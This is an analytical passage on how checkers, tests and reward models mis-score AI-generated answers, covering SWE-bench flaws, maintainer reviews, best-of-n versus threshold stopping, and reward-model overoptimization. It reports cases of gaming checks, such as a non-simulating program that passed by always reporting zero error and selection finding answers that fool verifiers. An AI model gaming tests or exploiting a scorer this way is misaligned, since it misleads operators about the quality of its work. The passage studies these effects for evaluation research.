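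False acceptances also occur in tests for much larger software. In the project behind *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, one task asked agents to build a fluid-flow simulator. A 134-line program that simulated nothing received full marks after the researchers changed the name of one output. It calculated answers from formulas printed in the instructions and always reported zero for an error measure that the tests should have computed themselves. In another task, the pass mark was 90% of 13 circuit designs, rounded to 12, so 12 correct designs could earn full marks. One circuit passed even though the checker had proved it wrong.

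### What maintainers would accept

A patch can fix the issue and still be unsuitable for the project. Stroebl and colleagues looked at code quality by asking models to follow simple style rules, such as a naming convention, a maximum line length or a comment on every line. For every model and rule they tested, programs that passed only the original tests broke the rules more often than programs that also passed the extended tests. Task difficulty may explain some of the difference, since hard exercises probably lead to both more mistakes and longer, messier code.

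METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a stricter standard than any test suite in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted. They weren't told which patches came from people. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions were noisy.

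METR corrected for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. With the corrected rates, maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests. Without the correction, it was 35 points lower.

Maintainers' fussiness over small details doesn't seem to explain the result. When METR also counted patches that the maintainer thought were more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were again about half their test scores. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard.

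The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch failed to fix the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality. Only the first two are errors in behaviour, so the rejections do not mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. The share that counts as wrong depends on what the operator needs. Someone who needs a working script can ignore most complaints about style, but a company that will maintain the code for years cannot.

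The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. These models are at least a year old, and they had no chance to respond to reviewers as a human contributor would. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

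### Tests that reject correct code

Tests also often reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark, in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or instructions for 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. For example, one task was to add support for type hints to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention, so a correct patch that gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one SymPy task described a single bug, but its tests covered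 three.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. A strong model is especially likely to fail when the tests are unfair. If all the other tasks were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated. METR found a much lower rate in a small sample. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one.

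As models improve, unfair tests cause a growing share of the remaining failures. Iyengar counted 26 issues in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted systems had solved. Some of these issues may just be hard. If an issue has an impossible test, though, an operator who keeps sampling will waste the whole budget on it.

A pass on such a task can also be misleading. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instructions did not clearly ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software it was fixing. The patch passed because the model had information about the original fix, so the pass is weak evidence of how it would handle a new issue.

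OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later found similar problems there. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, the top score must include passes on at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests from real projects are often too strict because developers write them to confirm one specific change and don't need them to accept other valid solutions.

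Brown and colleagues found two main reasons why tests in the competitive programming dataset CodeContests rejected solutions listed as correct. Some problems allow several right outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests were created by a program that altered existing ones, and some of the altered inputs broke the problem's rules. For example, an input might be zero when the problem promises a positive number, and correct programs can give different outputs for it.

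### How false rejections affect the search

A false rejection doesn't end the search, but it still lowers precision. The table below applies the success formula to a task with p = 0.3 and no limit on the number of draws.

| τ | f | Average draws until an answer passes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 5.4 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 15.4 | 46% |
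| 0 | 0.05 | 28.6 | 0% |

Rejecting half of the correct answers lowers precision from 90% to 81%. Accepting 5% more of the wrong answers has the same effect, because precision depends on the ratio of τ to f. A checker with a low f can therefore reject quite a few correct answers and still have high precision. False rejections also make the search longer, which an operator is more likely to notice than a search that ends too early.

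False rejections do more damage when the agent has no second attempt. In Iyengar's study, a coding agent solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified issues when it submitted its only patch without a check. When a model judge had to approve the patch first, the agent solved 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no other patch to submit.

In the last row of the table, the tests reject every correct answer, so the search always ends with a wrong one. The Pylint task is less harmful because any patch without the expected function name fails, whether it is right or wrong, so most searches would end with no answer.

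Strict tests can also favour easy problems. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) used model-written tests to select training examples. When they required answers to pass more tests, hard problems dropped out faster than easy ones. A stopping rule that used the same tests would probably leave more of the hard tasks unfinished.

### Flaky tests

Some tests give different results when they run twice on the same code. Brown and colleagues found such flaky tests in 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, and a few of these tests sometimes rejected even the human fix. In two problems, the tests were flaky because Python does not keep the items of a set in a fixed order. The human fix sorted the items, but some of the model's patches did not, so they passed only when the items happened to be in the right order.

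Repeated sampling makes this kind of luck more likely. If a wrong patch has a 5% chance of passing on any one run, the chance that at least one of 20 such patches passes is 64%. If the system reran the tests on any patch that passed, and the runs were independent, each wrong patch would have a 0.25% chance of passing twice, and the chance of accepting any of the 20 would fall to about 5%. A correct patch that passes 95% of the time would still pass both runs 90% of the time.

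Success rates were similar when Brown and colleagues removed the problems with flaky tests, so flakiness had little effect on the overall benchmark results. But an operator who samples many times on one of these problems could easily end up with a patch that passed by luck.

### Finding mistakes in the tests

Rejected answers can help reveal a faulty test. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, three models independently produced the same currency figures, which differed from the expected ones. The researchers found that the reference solution used a scaling factor the instructions never defined. But matching answers don't prove that the reference is wrong, since in another case four answers agreed with each other and the reference was right.

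The researchers also solved each case using the method that the instructions prescribed, to see whether it could meet the pass mark. The first time, they found four pass marks that the method could not meet. Comparing the tests with the reference solution had not revealed the problem, because the two can share mistaken assumptions.

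## Is the highest-scoring answer safer than the first that passes?

Model judges and reward models give scores, so an operator can either stop at the first answer that reaches a score threshold (stop-at-first-pass) or draw n answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-n). For the same average number of draws, a well-chosen threshold is usually more accurate, even though best-of-n compares several answers before returning one. With very large budgets, the two methods end up equally accurate.

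Both results come from Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*. They study one question at a time, with independent draws, and let stop-at-first-pass run until an answer passes. They prove that the accuracy of either method depends only on p and the checker's ROC curve for that question.

### The ROC curve for one question

Each threshold gives a true-accept rate τ and a false-accept rate f, and the ROC curve plots τ against f for all thresholds. If the threshold is so low that everything passes, both rates are 1, at the top right corner of the plot. Raising the threshold moves the point down and to the left until nothing passes and both rates are 0, at the origin. If the scores carry no information about correctness, right and wrong answers pass at the same rate and the curve is a straight diagonal.

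Two invented checkers give only high or low scores to answers from a generator that is right 20% of the time. The strict checker gives a high score to half of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The lenient checker gives a high score to every right answer and half of the wrong ones. Each checker's curve is two straight lines, which meet at f = 0.05 and τ = 0.5 for the strict checker and at f = 0.5 and τ = 1 for the lenient one. An operator can reach other points along the lines by accepting some answers at random, for example a third of the low-scoring ones in addition to all the high-scoring ones.

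The slope of the curve at any point is the probability that a right answer gets the corresponding score, divided by the probability that a wrong answer does. At the origin, where only the highest scores pass, the slope is 10 for the strict checker and 2 for the lenient one.

Only the ranking of the answers matters, so doubling every score has no effect. A reward model and a model judge with the same curve would also perform identically, even if they work differently.

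A curve that pools many questions can be misleading, because easy questions tend to get higher scores. Iyengar measured this effect for a model that scored patches for SWE-bench Verified. When patches from all issues were pooled, a correct patch outscored a wrong one 79% of the time. Among patches for the same issue, which are the ones the system has to choose between, the figure was 75%.

### Accuracy for the same number of draws

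The table below shows how often each method returns a right answer with the two invented checkers. For stop-at-first-pass, the operator sets the threshold so that the average number of draws matches the first column, accepting or rejecting some answers at random where necessary.

| Draws (average or n) | Strict checker, first pass | Strict checker, best-of-n | Lenient checker, first pass | Lenient checker, best-of-n |
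|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 27% | 33% | 28% |
| 4 | 45% | 39% | 33% | 32% |
| 7 | 70% | 51% | 33% | 33% |
| 20 | 71% | 68% | 33% | 33% |

Stop-at-first-pass never does worse than best-of-n, and with the strict checker and seven draws it leads by almost 20 percentage points. Best-of-n does badly in that case because 35% of the time none of the seven answers gets a high score, so it returns a low-scoring one. At other times it draws several high-scoring answers when one would be enough. Stop-at-first-pass saves those extra draws and uses them on searches whose first answers fail.

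Dorner and colleagues prove that this holds for any checker with a concave ROC curve, which means that a higher score is never weaker evidence of correctness. With an average of n draws, stop-at-first-pass returns a random answer from the top 1/n of everything the generator could produce, ranked by score. Best-of-n often draws no answer from that group (35% of the time when n = 10), and it is never more likely than stop-at-first-pass to return an answer from any given part of it. So if higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to be right as lower-scoring ones, best-of-n can't be right more often.

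The accuracy of best-of-n also has an exact formula. Take a wrong answer that a share f of the other wrong answers outscore. A fresh draw outscores it with probability s(f) = pτ(f) + (1 − p)f, where τ(f) is the height of the ROC curve at f. The wrong answer wins if none of the other n − 1 draws outscores it. Averaging over wrong answers and counting all n positions gives

accuracy of best-of-n = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ (1 − s(f))^(n−1) df.

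If the checker is perfect, τ(f) is always 1 and the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The comparison changes if both methods have the same maximum number of draws instead of the same average. Suppose the system uses the strict checker and may draw at most seven answers. Best-of-n returns a right answer 51% of the time and a wrong one 49% of the time. Stop-at-first-pass returns a right answer 47% of the time, a wrong one 19% of the time, and nothing in the remaining 35%, using 4.7 draws on average. Best-of-n finds slightly more right answers, but stop-at-first-pass is much safer if wrong answers are harmful.

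Iyengar's results on SWE-bench Verified show the advantage of best-of-n when the number of attempts is fixed. A coding agent made up to 16 attempts at each issue, and a model scored the patches. With two or more attempts, the highest-scoring patch was correct more often than a patch picked at random from those above a threshold, at every threshold tested. The system had already made all the attempts, so stopping early saved no computation, and an issue with no patch above the threshold counted as a failure.

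### Large budgets depend on the highest scores

As the operator raises the threshold, both τ and f shrink towards zero. Close to the origin, the ROC curve is almost a straight line with some slope m, so τ is about m × f. Putting this into the formula for precision gives

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)) ≈ mfp / (mfp + f(1 − p)) = mp / (mp + 1 − p).

The f cancels, so a stricter threshold eventually stops helping. With p = 0.2, the limit is 2/2.8, or about 71%, for a slope of 10, and 0.4/1.2, or about 33%, for a slope of 2. Reaching 95% would require a slope of 76.

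Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n has the same limit. The formula has one exception, which is when some right answers score higher than every wrong answer. The curve then starts above the origin, and both methods can reach 100%.

When best-of-n draws many answers, its result depends mostly on how the checker ranks the highest-scoring ones. With two draws, it returns an answer from the top 1% of scores only 2% of the time. With 100 draws it does so 63% of the time, and with 1,000 draws it almost always does, so how the checker ranks the other 99% of answers hardly matters.

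With a small budget, accuracy depends on the bulk of the scores instead. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) point out in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that a second draw helps only if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. This probability equals the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of a checker's quality. The lenient checker has the larger area, 0.75 against 0.725 for the strict one, and is slightly better with two draws. But with 20 draws, the answer it selects is right less than half as often as the strict checker's. An operator who chose between them by area would therefore choose the worse one for a large budget.

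Even when the highest scores are reliable, accuracy can improve slowly as n grows. Yano and colleagues consider normally distributed scores, with the same spread for right and wrong answers but a higher average for right ones. The slope then grows without limit towards the origin, so the accuracy of best-of-n eventually approaches 100%. But the error shrinks much more slowly than the exponential rate of a perfect scorer. If the wrong answers have the wider spread, the slope at the origin is zero and accuracy eventually falls, which cannot happen with a concave curve.

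Many judges give only a few different scores, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10. Iyengar proves that, with such a judge, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches the share of answers with the highest score that occurs that are right, as n grows. Suppose a judge gives 30% of answers a 10, and 80% of those are right. With ten draws, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets a 10, and the system picks at random among those that do. Its accuracy will never get far beyond 80%, because the judge cannot rank one 10 above another. Taking the first answer that meets a threshold has the same problem, because the operator can't set the threshold above 10.

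How often the highest-scoring answer is right can differ greatly between subjects. Iyengar tested Weaver, a system that combines many judges and reward models into one score, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score out of 4 to 64 was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection based on the verdicts of individual judges. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for selection using a single call to one judge per answer.

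Weaver probably did worse than a single judge on GPQA because its high scores were weaker evidence of correctness on science questions than on mathematics. GPQA is also harder for the generator, but that cannot explain the result, because Weaver and the judge chose among answers from the same model. An operator who had tested Weaver only on MATH-500 would not have seen this weakness.

### Why small budgets do not predict large ones

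Suppose an operator has measured the accuracy of stop-at-first-pass at every average budget up to ten draws. Suppose also that at ten draws, the threshold accepts the top-scoring 10% of answers, and half of these are right. A larger budget needs a stricter threshold, which accepts only some of these answers, but none of the measurements depend on how the checker ranks answers within the top 10%.

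Dorner and colleagues use this gap to build two checkers that both fit everything the operator has measured. One ranks all the wrong answers in the top group above all the right ones, so accuracy falls to 0% as the budget grows. The other ranks the right answers first, and accuracy rises to 100%.

Assuming that the ROC curve is concave rules out the fall to 0%, but little else. If accuracy is still rising at ten draws, it could level off at its current 50% or continue to 100%. It levels off if the rest of the ROC curve is a straight line to the origin, and reaches 100% if the curve continues at its current slope and meets the vertical axis above the origin. If accuracy is exactly flat at ten draws, concavity implies that it will stay flat. But measurements are too noisy to distinguish flat accuracy from slowly rising accuracy, and the operator would also have to know that the ROC curve is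 concave.

The result for best-of-n is similar, and a very small change to the scores is enough to produce it. Suppose p = 0.2 and one wrong answer in 8,000 scores higher than every right answer. Such an answer turns up about once in 10,000 draws, so it lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point at any budget up to 100 draws, and a test with 100 draws would almost certainly miss it. But in 10,000 draws it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and best-of-n selects it whenever it appears.

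These are worst cases, and real scorers may behave better. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied 185 sets of scored answers and found that the typical best-of-n curve came within about 3 points of its highest accuracy by ten draws. Short-range forecasts can also be accurate. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar fitted a simple curve to the results of two to six attempts and predicted how often the highest-scoring patch would be correct with up to 16 attempts, with an average error of 1.6 points.

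But Sarkar and Baichoo prove that the number of answers an operator needs for a guarantee grows at least in proportion to the largest budget of interest, because a rare, high-scoring answer could always change the result. With no assumptions about the scores, estimating accuracy to within about 3 points at every budget up to 1,024 draws, with 95% confidence, takes at least 19,000 answers on average. These can be spread over all the questions in a benchmark.

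### Experiments on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested their theory with Qwen3 and Llama models, using them to answer mathematics questions and to judge the answers. A judge reasoned about each answer, then scored it from 0 to 10. In some experiments, they averaged five such scores to get a finer scale.

The researchers first drew 1,000 answers to each of a few questions from GSM8K, the easier of the two benchmarks. The formulas closely matched the simulated accuracy. However, the researchers used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the ROC curves and to run the simulations, so the match confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that the formulas can predict new results. They had also picked questions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, had at first answered incorrectly.

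One of these questions shows the problem with extrapolation. With Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, best-of-n was almost equally accurate with every judge up to three draws. Beyond three draws, accuracy differed between judges, because their ROC curves were similar in the top right corner but had different slopes near the origin. On another question, with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, stop-at-first-pass consistently beat best-of-n even though one judge's curve was not fully concave, so the theorem's assumption may be stricter than necessary.

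The researchers then ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and two larger Qwen3 models, of 4 and 32 billion parameters, as judges. They limited stop-at-first-pass to 25 draws and counted a question as wrong if no answer passed. On both benchmarks, stop-at-first-pass was more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, until best-of-n caught up at larger budgets. On GSM8K, the two judges gave the same accuracy at small budgets but clearly different accuracy at larger ones, so someone who tested only small budgets could have missed the effect of the choice of judge.

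All of these generators are small models from 2025 or earlier, and GSM8K is easy for current models. The theorems don't depend on the models, but the difference between the two methods in practice does, and these experiments don't show how large it would be for a stronger generator.

### What the comparison leaves out

The number of draws doesn't measure waiting time. Best-of-n can generate all its answers at once, while stop-at-first-pass has to wait for each verdict before drawing again. With the strict checker from the table, a search that accepts only high scores takes an average of 7.1 sequential draws, and about one search in 20 takes more than 20. If a user is waiting, best-of-n may be worth its lower accuracy. Anthropic used best-of-n in a "high compute" mode for Claude 4 in 2025, according to Dorner and colleagues.

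Drawing answers in small batches takes more draws but fewer rounds. If the system draws four answers at a time and stops when any of them gets a high score, it makes 8.8 draws on average with the strict checker instead of 7.1. These take only 2.2 rounds, and the accuracy is still 71%.

The threshold is also harder to set than n. In the theorem, the operator chooses a threshold for each question so that the average number of draws is exactly n. This requires knowing how the checker will score answers to that question before the system has drawn any. With one threshold for all questions, some searches stop immediately and others run until they reach a cap. Best-of-n doesn't require knowing the scores in advance, and its computation is easy to plan because every question gets n draws.

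An operator may also want to limit how far selection changes the generator's usual output, for example to keep its answers varied. Stop-at-first-pass can exceed this limit because it returns only answers that pass, which makes each of them 1/s times as likely as before, where s is the share of the generator's answers that pass. Mukherjee and colleagues propose a version that sometimes accepts a failing answer to stay within the limit. They find that methods of this kind work better than best-of-n when the limit is tight and worse when it is loose.

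## When does more sampling make the chosen answer worse?

With a fixed pass/fail checker and independent draws, more sampling doesn't make the accepted answer to a given task less reliable. The success rate on that task levels off at the precision ceiling.

Best-of-n works differently, because each extra draw tends to raise the score that an answer needs to win. Let u be an answer's rank, meaning the share of the generator's answers to the same question that score lower. Let q(u) be the chance that an answer of that rank is right. The winner of n draws has rank u with probability density n × u^(n−1), so

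accuracy of best-of-n = ∫₀¹ q(u) × n u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, the chosen answer's rank approaches 1, and accuracy approaches the value of q at the top of the ranking. Accuracy can fall only if the ROC curve is not concave, which means that somewhere in the ranking, answers with higher scores are less likely to be right.

In an invented example, an answer that scores higher than a fraction u of all answers has probability q(u) = 0.8u of being right, except in the top 1%, where only 20% of answers are right. Best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, is right 39% of the time with one draw, 67% with 11, 41% with 100 and 20% with 1,000. If an operator instead used the same scorer as a pass/fail checker that accepts any answer in the top 10%, 70% of accepted answers would be right, however long the search ran. The decline therefore comes from selecting for ever higher scores when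 the scorer is unreliable at the top.

### The first measurements

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave an early report of such a decline in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K. They trained a 6-billion-parameter checker to estimate the probability that a solution was right, using 100 solutions to each training problem. At test time, the system returned the solution with the highest estimate. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall.

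Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a large enough search finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They did not test this directly, but another of their results fits it. With 3,200 solutions per problem, a vote among about 30 of the highest-scoring solutions worked best, so the top solution alone was less reliable than the vote. The training labels may have contributed, since any solution with the correct final answer was labelled correct, even if its reasoning was flawed.

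Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge thousands of answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then selected the answers with the highest proxy scores and recorded those answers' gold scores.

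To measure how hard each method selects, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the selected answers have moved from the generator's usual output. For best-of-n,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms, in units called nats. The formula follows from the density above. The average of log(n u^(n−1)) over winners is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n.

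With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd),

where zero is the average score of a single draw. The coefficient α sets the initial gain and β the later loss. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Since divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the fall is very gradual when plotted against the number of draws. The table applies the curve to an invented case in which the peak comes at 100 draws.

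| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 56% |

In this case, the gain would not disappear until about 5 million draws. An operator who took 1,000 draws per question, ten times the number at the peak, would lose little quality but would pay for 900 useless draws.

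Gao and colleagues chose the curve after seeing results up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on a new experiment with up to 60,000. That test is stronger evidence for the curve than a fit made after the fact. They also found that β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so selection could go further before the gold score declined. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's.

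OpenAI reported in its post on Goodhart's law that reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to diverge that far. But Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n reaches both its gains and its losses at a much smaller divergence than reinforcement learning does, so 60,000 draws isn't a safe limit for best-of-n.

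Another limitation is that the gold model is itself a reward model, so it and the proxies may share mistakes that people would notice. The generators were versions of GPT-3, and the gold score measures preference rather than correctness.

### What later experiments found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), matched the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form they had used for best-of-n, matched them about equally well. The evidence is therefore better for a rise followed by a fall than for either exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study also varied the amount of preference data but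 found no explicit law for its effect.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured correctness instead of preference. They generated answers with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and their main scorer was a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard accuracies are low even for a small model, so grading or answer format may have affected them.

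These declines are much steeper than the curve in the table. A reward model trained on conversations may be a particularly poor guide to correct reasoning. When Yu and colleagues penalised answers that were unlike the generator's typical output, the loss on GSM8K shrank from 7.7 points to 1.5. This suggests that most of the harm came from unusual answers, on which the reward model was unreliable.

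### How the tails of the error decide the outcome

A simple model shows why, as more answers are sampled, some imperfect scorers keep improving the chosen answer while others eventually make it worse. In this model, each answer's score is its true value V plus an error X, and we assume for now that V and X are independent.

If both are normally distributed, a high score is partly real and partly luck. The expected true value of an answer with score U is

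average V + (U − average U) × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

With equal variances, half of any excess score is real. The winner's score overstates its quality, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so more draws always help. Gao and colleagues used this formula to argue that ordinary noise could not explain their results, because it would never have made the gold score fall.

The outcome changes if the error has a heavy tail, which means that large errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains why. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of values that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean also reach 5. A very high score from error alone would require an extremely rare error, so a good answer with a moderate error is more likely. With heavy tails, a huge error isn't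 much rarer than a large one, so the highest scores come mostly from mediocre answers with huge errors.

The next table compares the expected true value of the answer chosen by each of three scorers. True values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second scorer's error is also normal, with the same standard deviation. The third scores answers perfectly, except that one in 1,000, regardless of quality, gets a score high enough to beat everything else, which is a crude version of a heavy tail.

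| Draws | Perfect scorer | Normal error | Rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Up to 100 draws, the scorer with rare huge errors is clearly better than the one with normal errors. By 10,000 draws, the scorer with rare huge errors is useless, because the pool almost always contains a badly overrated answer.

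*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for answers that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of these answers returns to the generator's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper bound, expected true value grows without bound. The same results hold for best-of-n as n grows, because picking the highest-scoring of n answers is equivalent to picking a random answer above a randomly varying threshold.

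Correctness has an upper limit, so the results look different when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose a right answer scores 1 + X and a wrong one scores X. Above a threshold t,

odds of correctness = p/(1 − p) × P(X > t − 1)/P(X > t).

The last fraction is τ/f, so this is the odds rule again. With normal errors, the fraction grows without limit and accuracy approaches 100%, as in the previous section. With an exponential tail, the fraction is constant and accuracy levels off. With a heavy, smoothly declining tail, the fraction returns to 1 and accuracy falls back to p.

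A commenter on the 2023 post objected that "catastrophic" is a strong word for returning to the average. Thomas and Kwa replied that they meant it by analogy with "catastrophic forgetting", in which a trained model completely loses a skill. An operator would pay a large bill for answers no better than a single draw, though under these assumptions the answers could not be worse than a single draw either.

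### Errors that depend on the answer

In practice, more sampling can make the chosen answer worse than a single draw. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted eventually falls below the quality of a single draw, and an accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is probably below it too. Independent errors can't explain this, so the scorer must overrate certain kinds of bad answers.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in their experiments to extremal Goodhart, in which selection favors answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Its error then grows with length and is no longer random noise.

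Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails by scoring 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores were close to normal. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens reached only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so they concluded that dependence between error and value was the more likely explanation for the 2022 declines. But they could not rule out that stronger searches would find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had them. A sample of 16,000 also provides little evidence about errors that occur once in 100,000 answers.

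Dependence between error and true value can do damage even when the errors are unbiased and have light tails. In one of their examples, true value is again normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and the scorer rates all other answers perfectly. As more answers are sampled, selection stops finding the best ones, even though the scorer never misjudges them, because a mediocre answer with a lucky error reaches a very high score far more often than an excellent answer does.

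Kwa and colleagues state that the expected true value goes to 0 in this example as the threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, because among the answers with noisy scores, those worth nearly 1 need the least upward noise to pass a high threshold. Their main point still holds, since with the same noise on every answer the expected value would grow without limit. For answers scoring above 1, the expected true value is about 0.7. It falls to about 0.3 for answers scoring above 4, and then climbs slowly towards 1 as the threshold rises further.

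### Is there always a single peak?

According to a theorem by Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the expected true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as n grows. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call this result the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it does not make a decline inevitable.

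As stated, the theorem is too strong. It covers any true reward that is bounded and non-negative, and the fuller version in the paper's appendix adds only that the reward must not be zero everywhere. But suppose the average true reward at rank u is

1 + cos(log(1 − u)).

This stays between 0 and 2, so it meets every condition on the reward. It oscillates increasingly fast towards the top of the ranking, which makes the expected reward of best-of-n oscillate as n grows. The expected reward is 1.5 with one draw, falls to about 0.46 at 17 draws, rises to 1.52 at about 400, and falls again to 0.48 at about 9,200. For large n it is approximately 1 + 0.52 × cos(log n + 0.30), so it never converges.

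The proof misapplies a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. The theorem limits how often a weighted average can change sign as the weights change with n, but only if the function being averaged stays the same. In the proof, that function also changes with n.

A narrower version does hold. Let q(u) now be the average true reward at rank u, and q′(u) its slope. Integration by parts gives

rate of change of quality with n = ∫₀¹ q′(u) × (−log u) × u^n du.

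Only the weight u^n now depends on n, so Karlin's theorem applies. It implies that, as n grows, the quality of the chosen answer changes direction no more often than q does. If q, the average true reward at each rank, rises and then falls once, the quality of best-of-n has at most one peak. If q is smooth and falls at the highest ranks, quality must eventually decline, though perhaps only slightly.

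The condition is easy to check against labelled answers, and it also works for a whole benchmark if q averages over questions at each rank. Real reward models probably don't oscillate like the cosine example, but a scorer with two weaknesses, one among fairly high scores and another at the very top, could produce two peaks. A method that looks for a single turning point, such as the paper's HedgeTune, might then stop at the wrong one.

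Khalaf and colleagues also showed in experiments that a proxy can make selection worse even if it misjudges only a small share of answers. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy exact for all but the top-scoring 5%, where higher scores meant lower quality. With 50 draws, there is a 92% chance that at least one answer comes from that 5%. From about that point onwards, a softened form of best-of-n, which sometimes returns a lower-scoring answer, achieved about 10% more true reward than the standard form. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on labels from a larger one. With some of these models, true reward rose and then fell as the number of draws increased. With others, selection reduced true reward from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all.

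### How far selection can amplify a small average error

Developers usually report a reward model's average accuracy, but this is weak evidence of how reliable the model is when it picks one answer from many. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use ε² for the reward model's mean squared error over the generator's ordinary answers. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer up to n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so the mean squared error over the chosen answers can be as high as n × ε².

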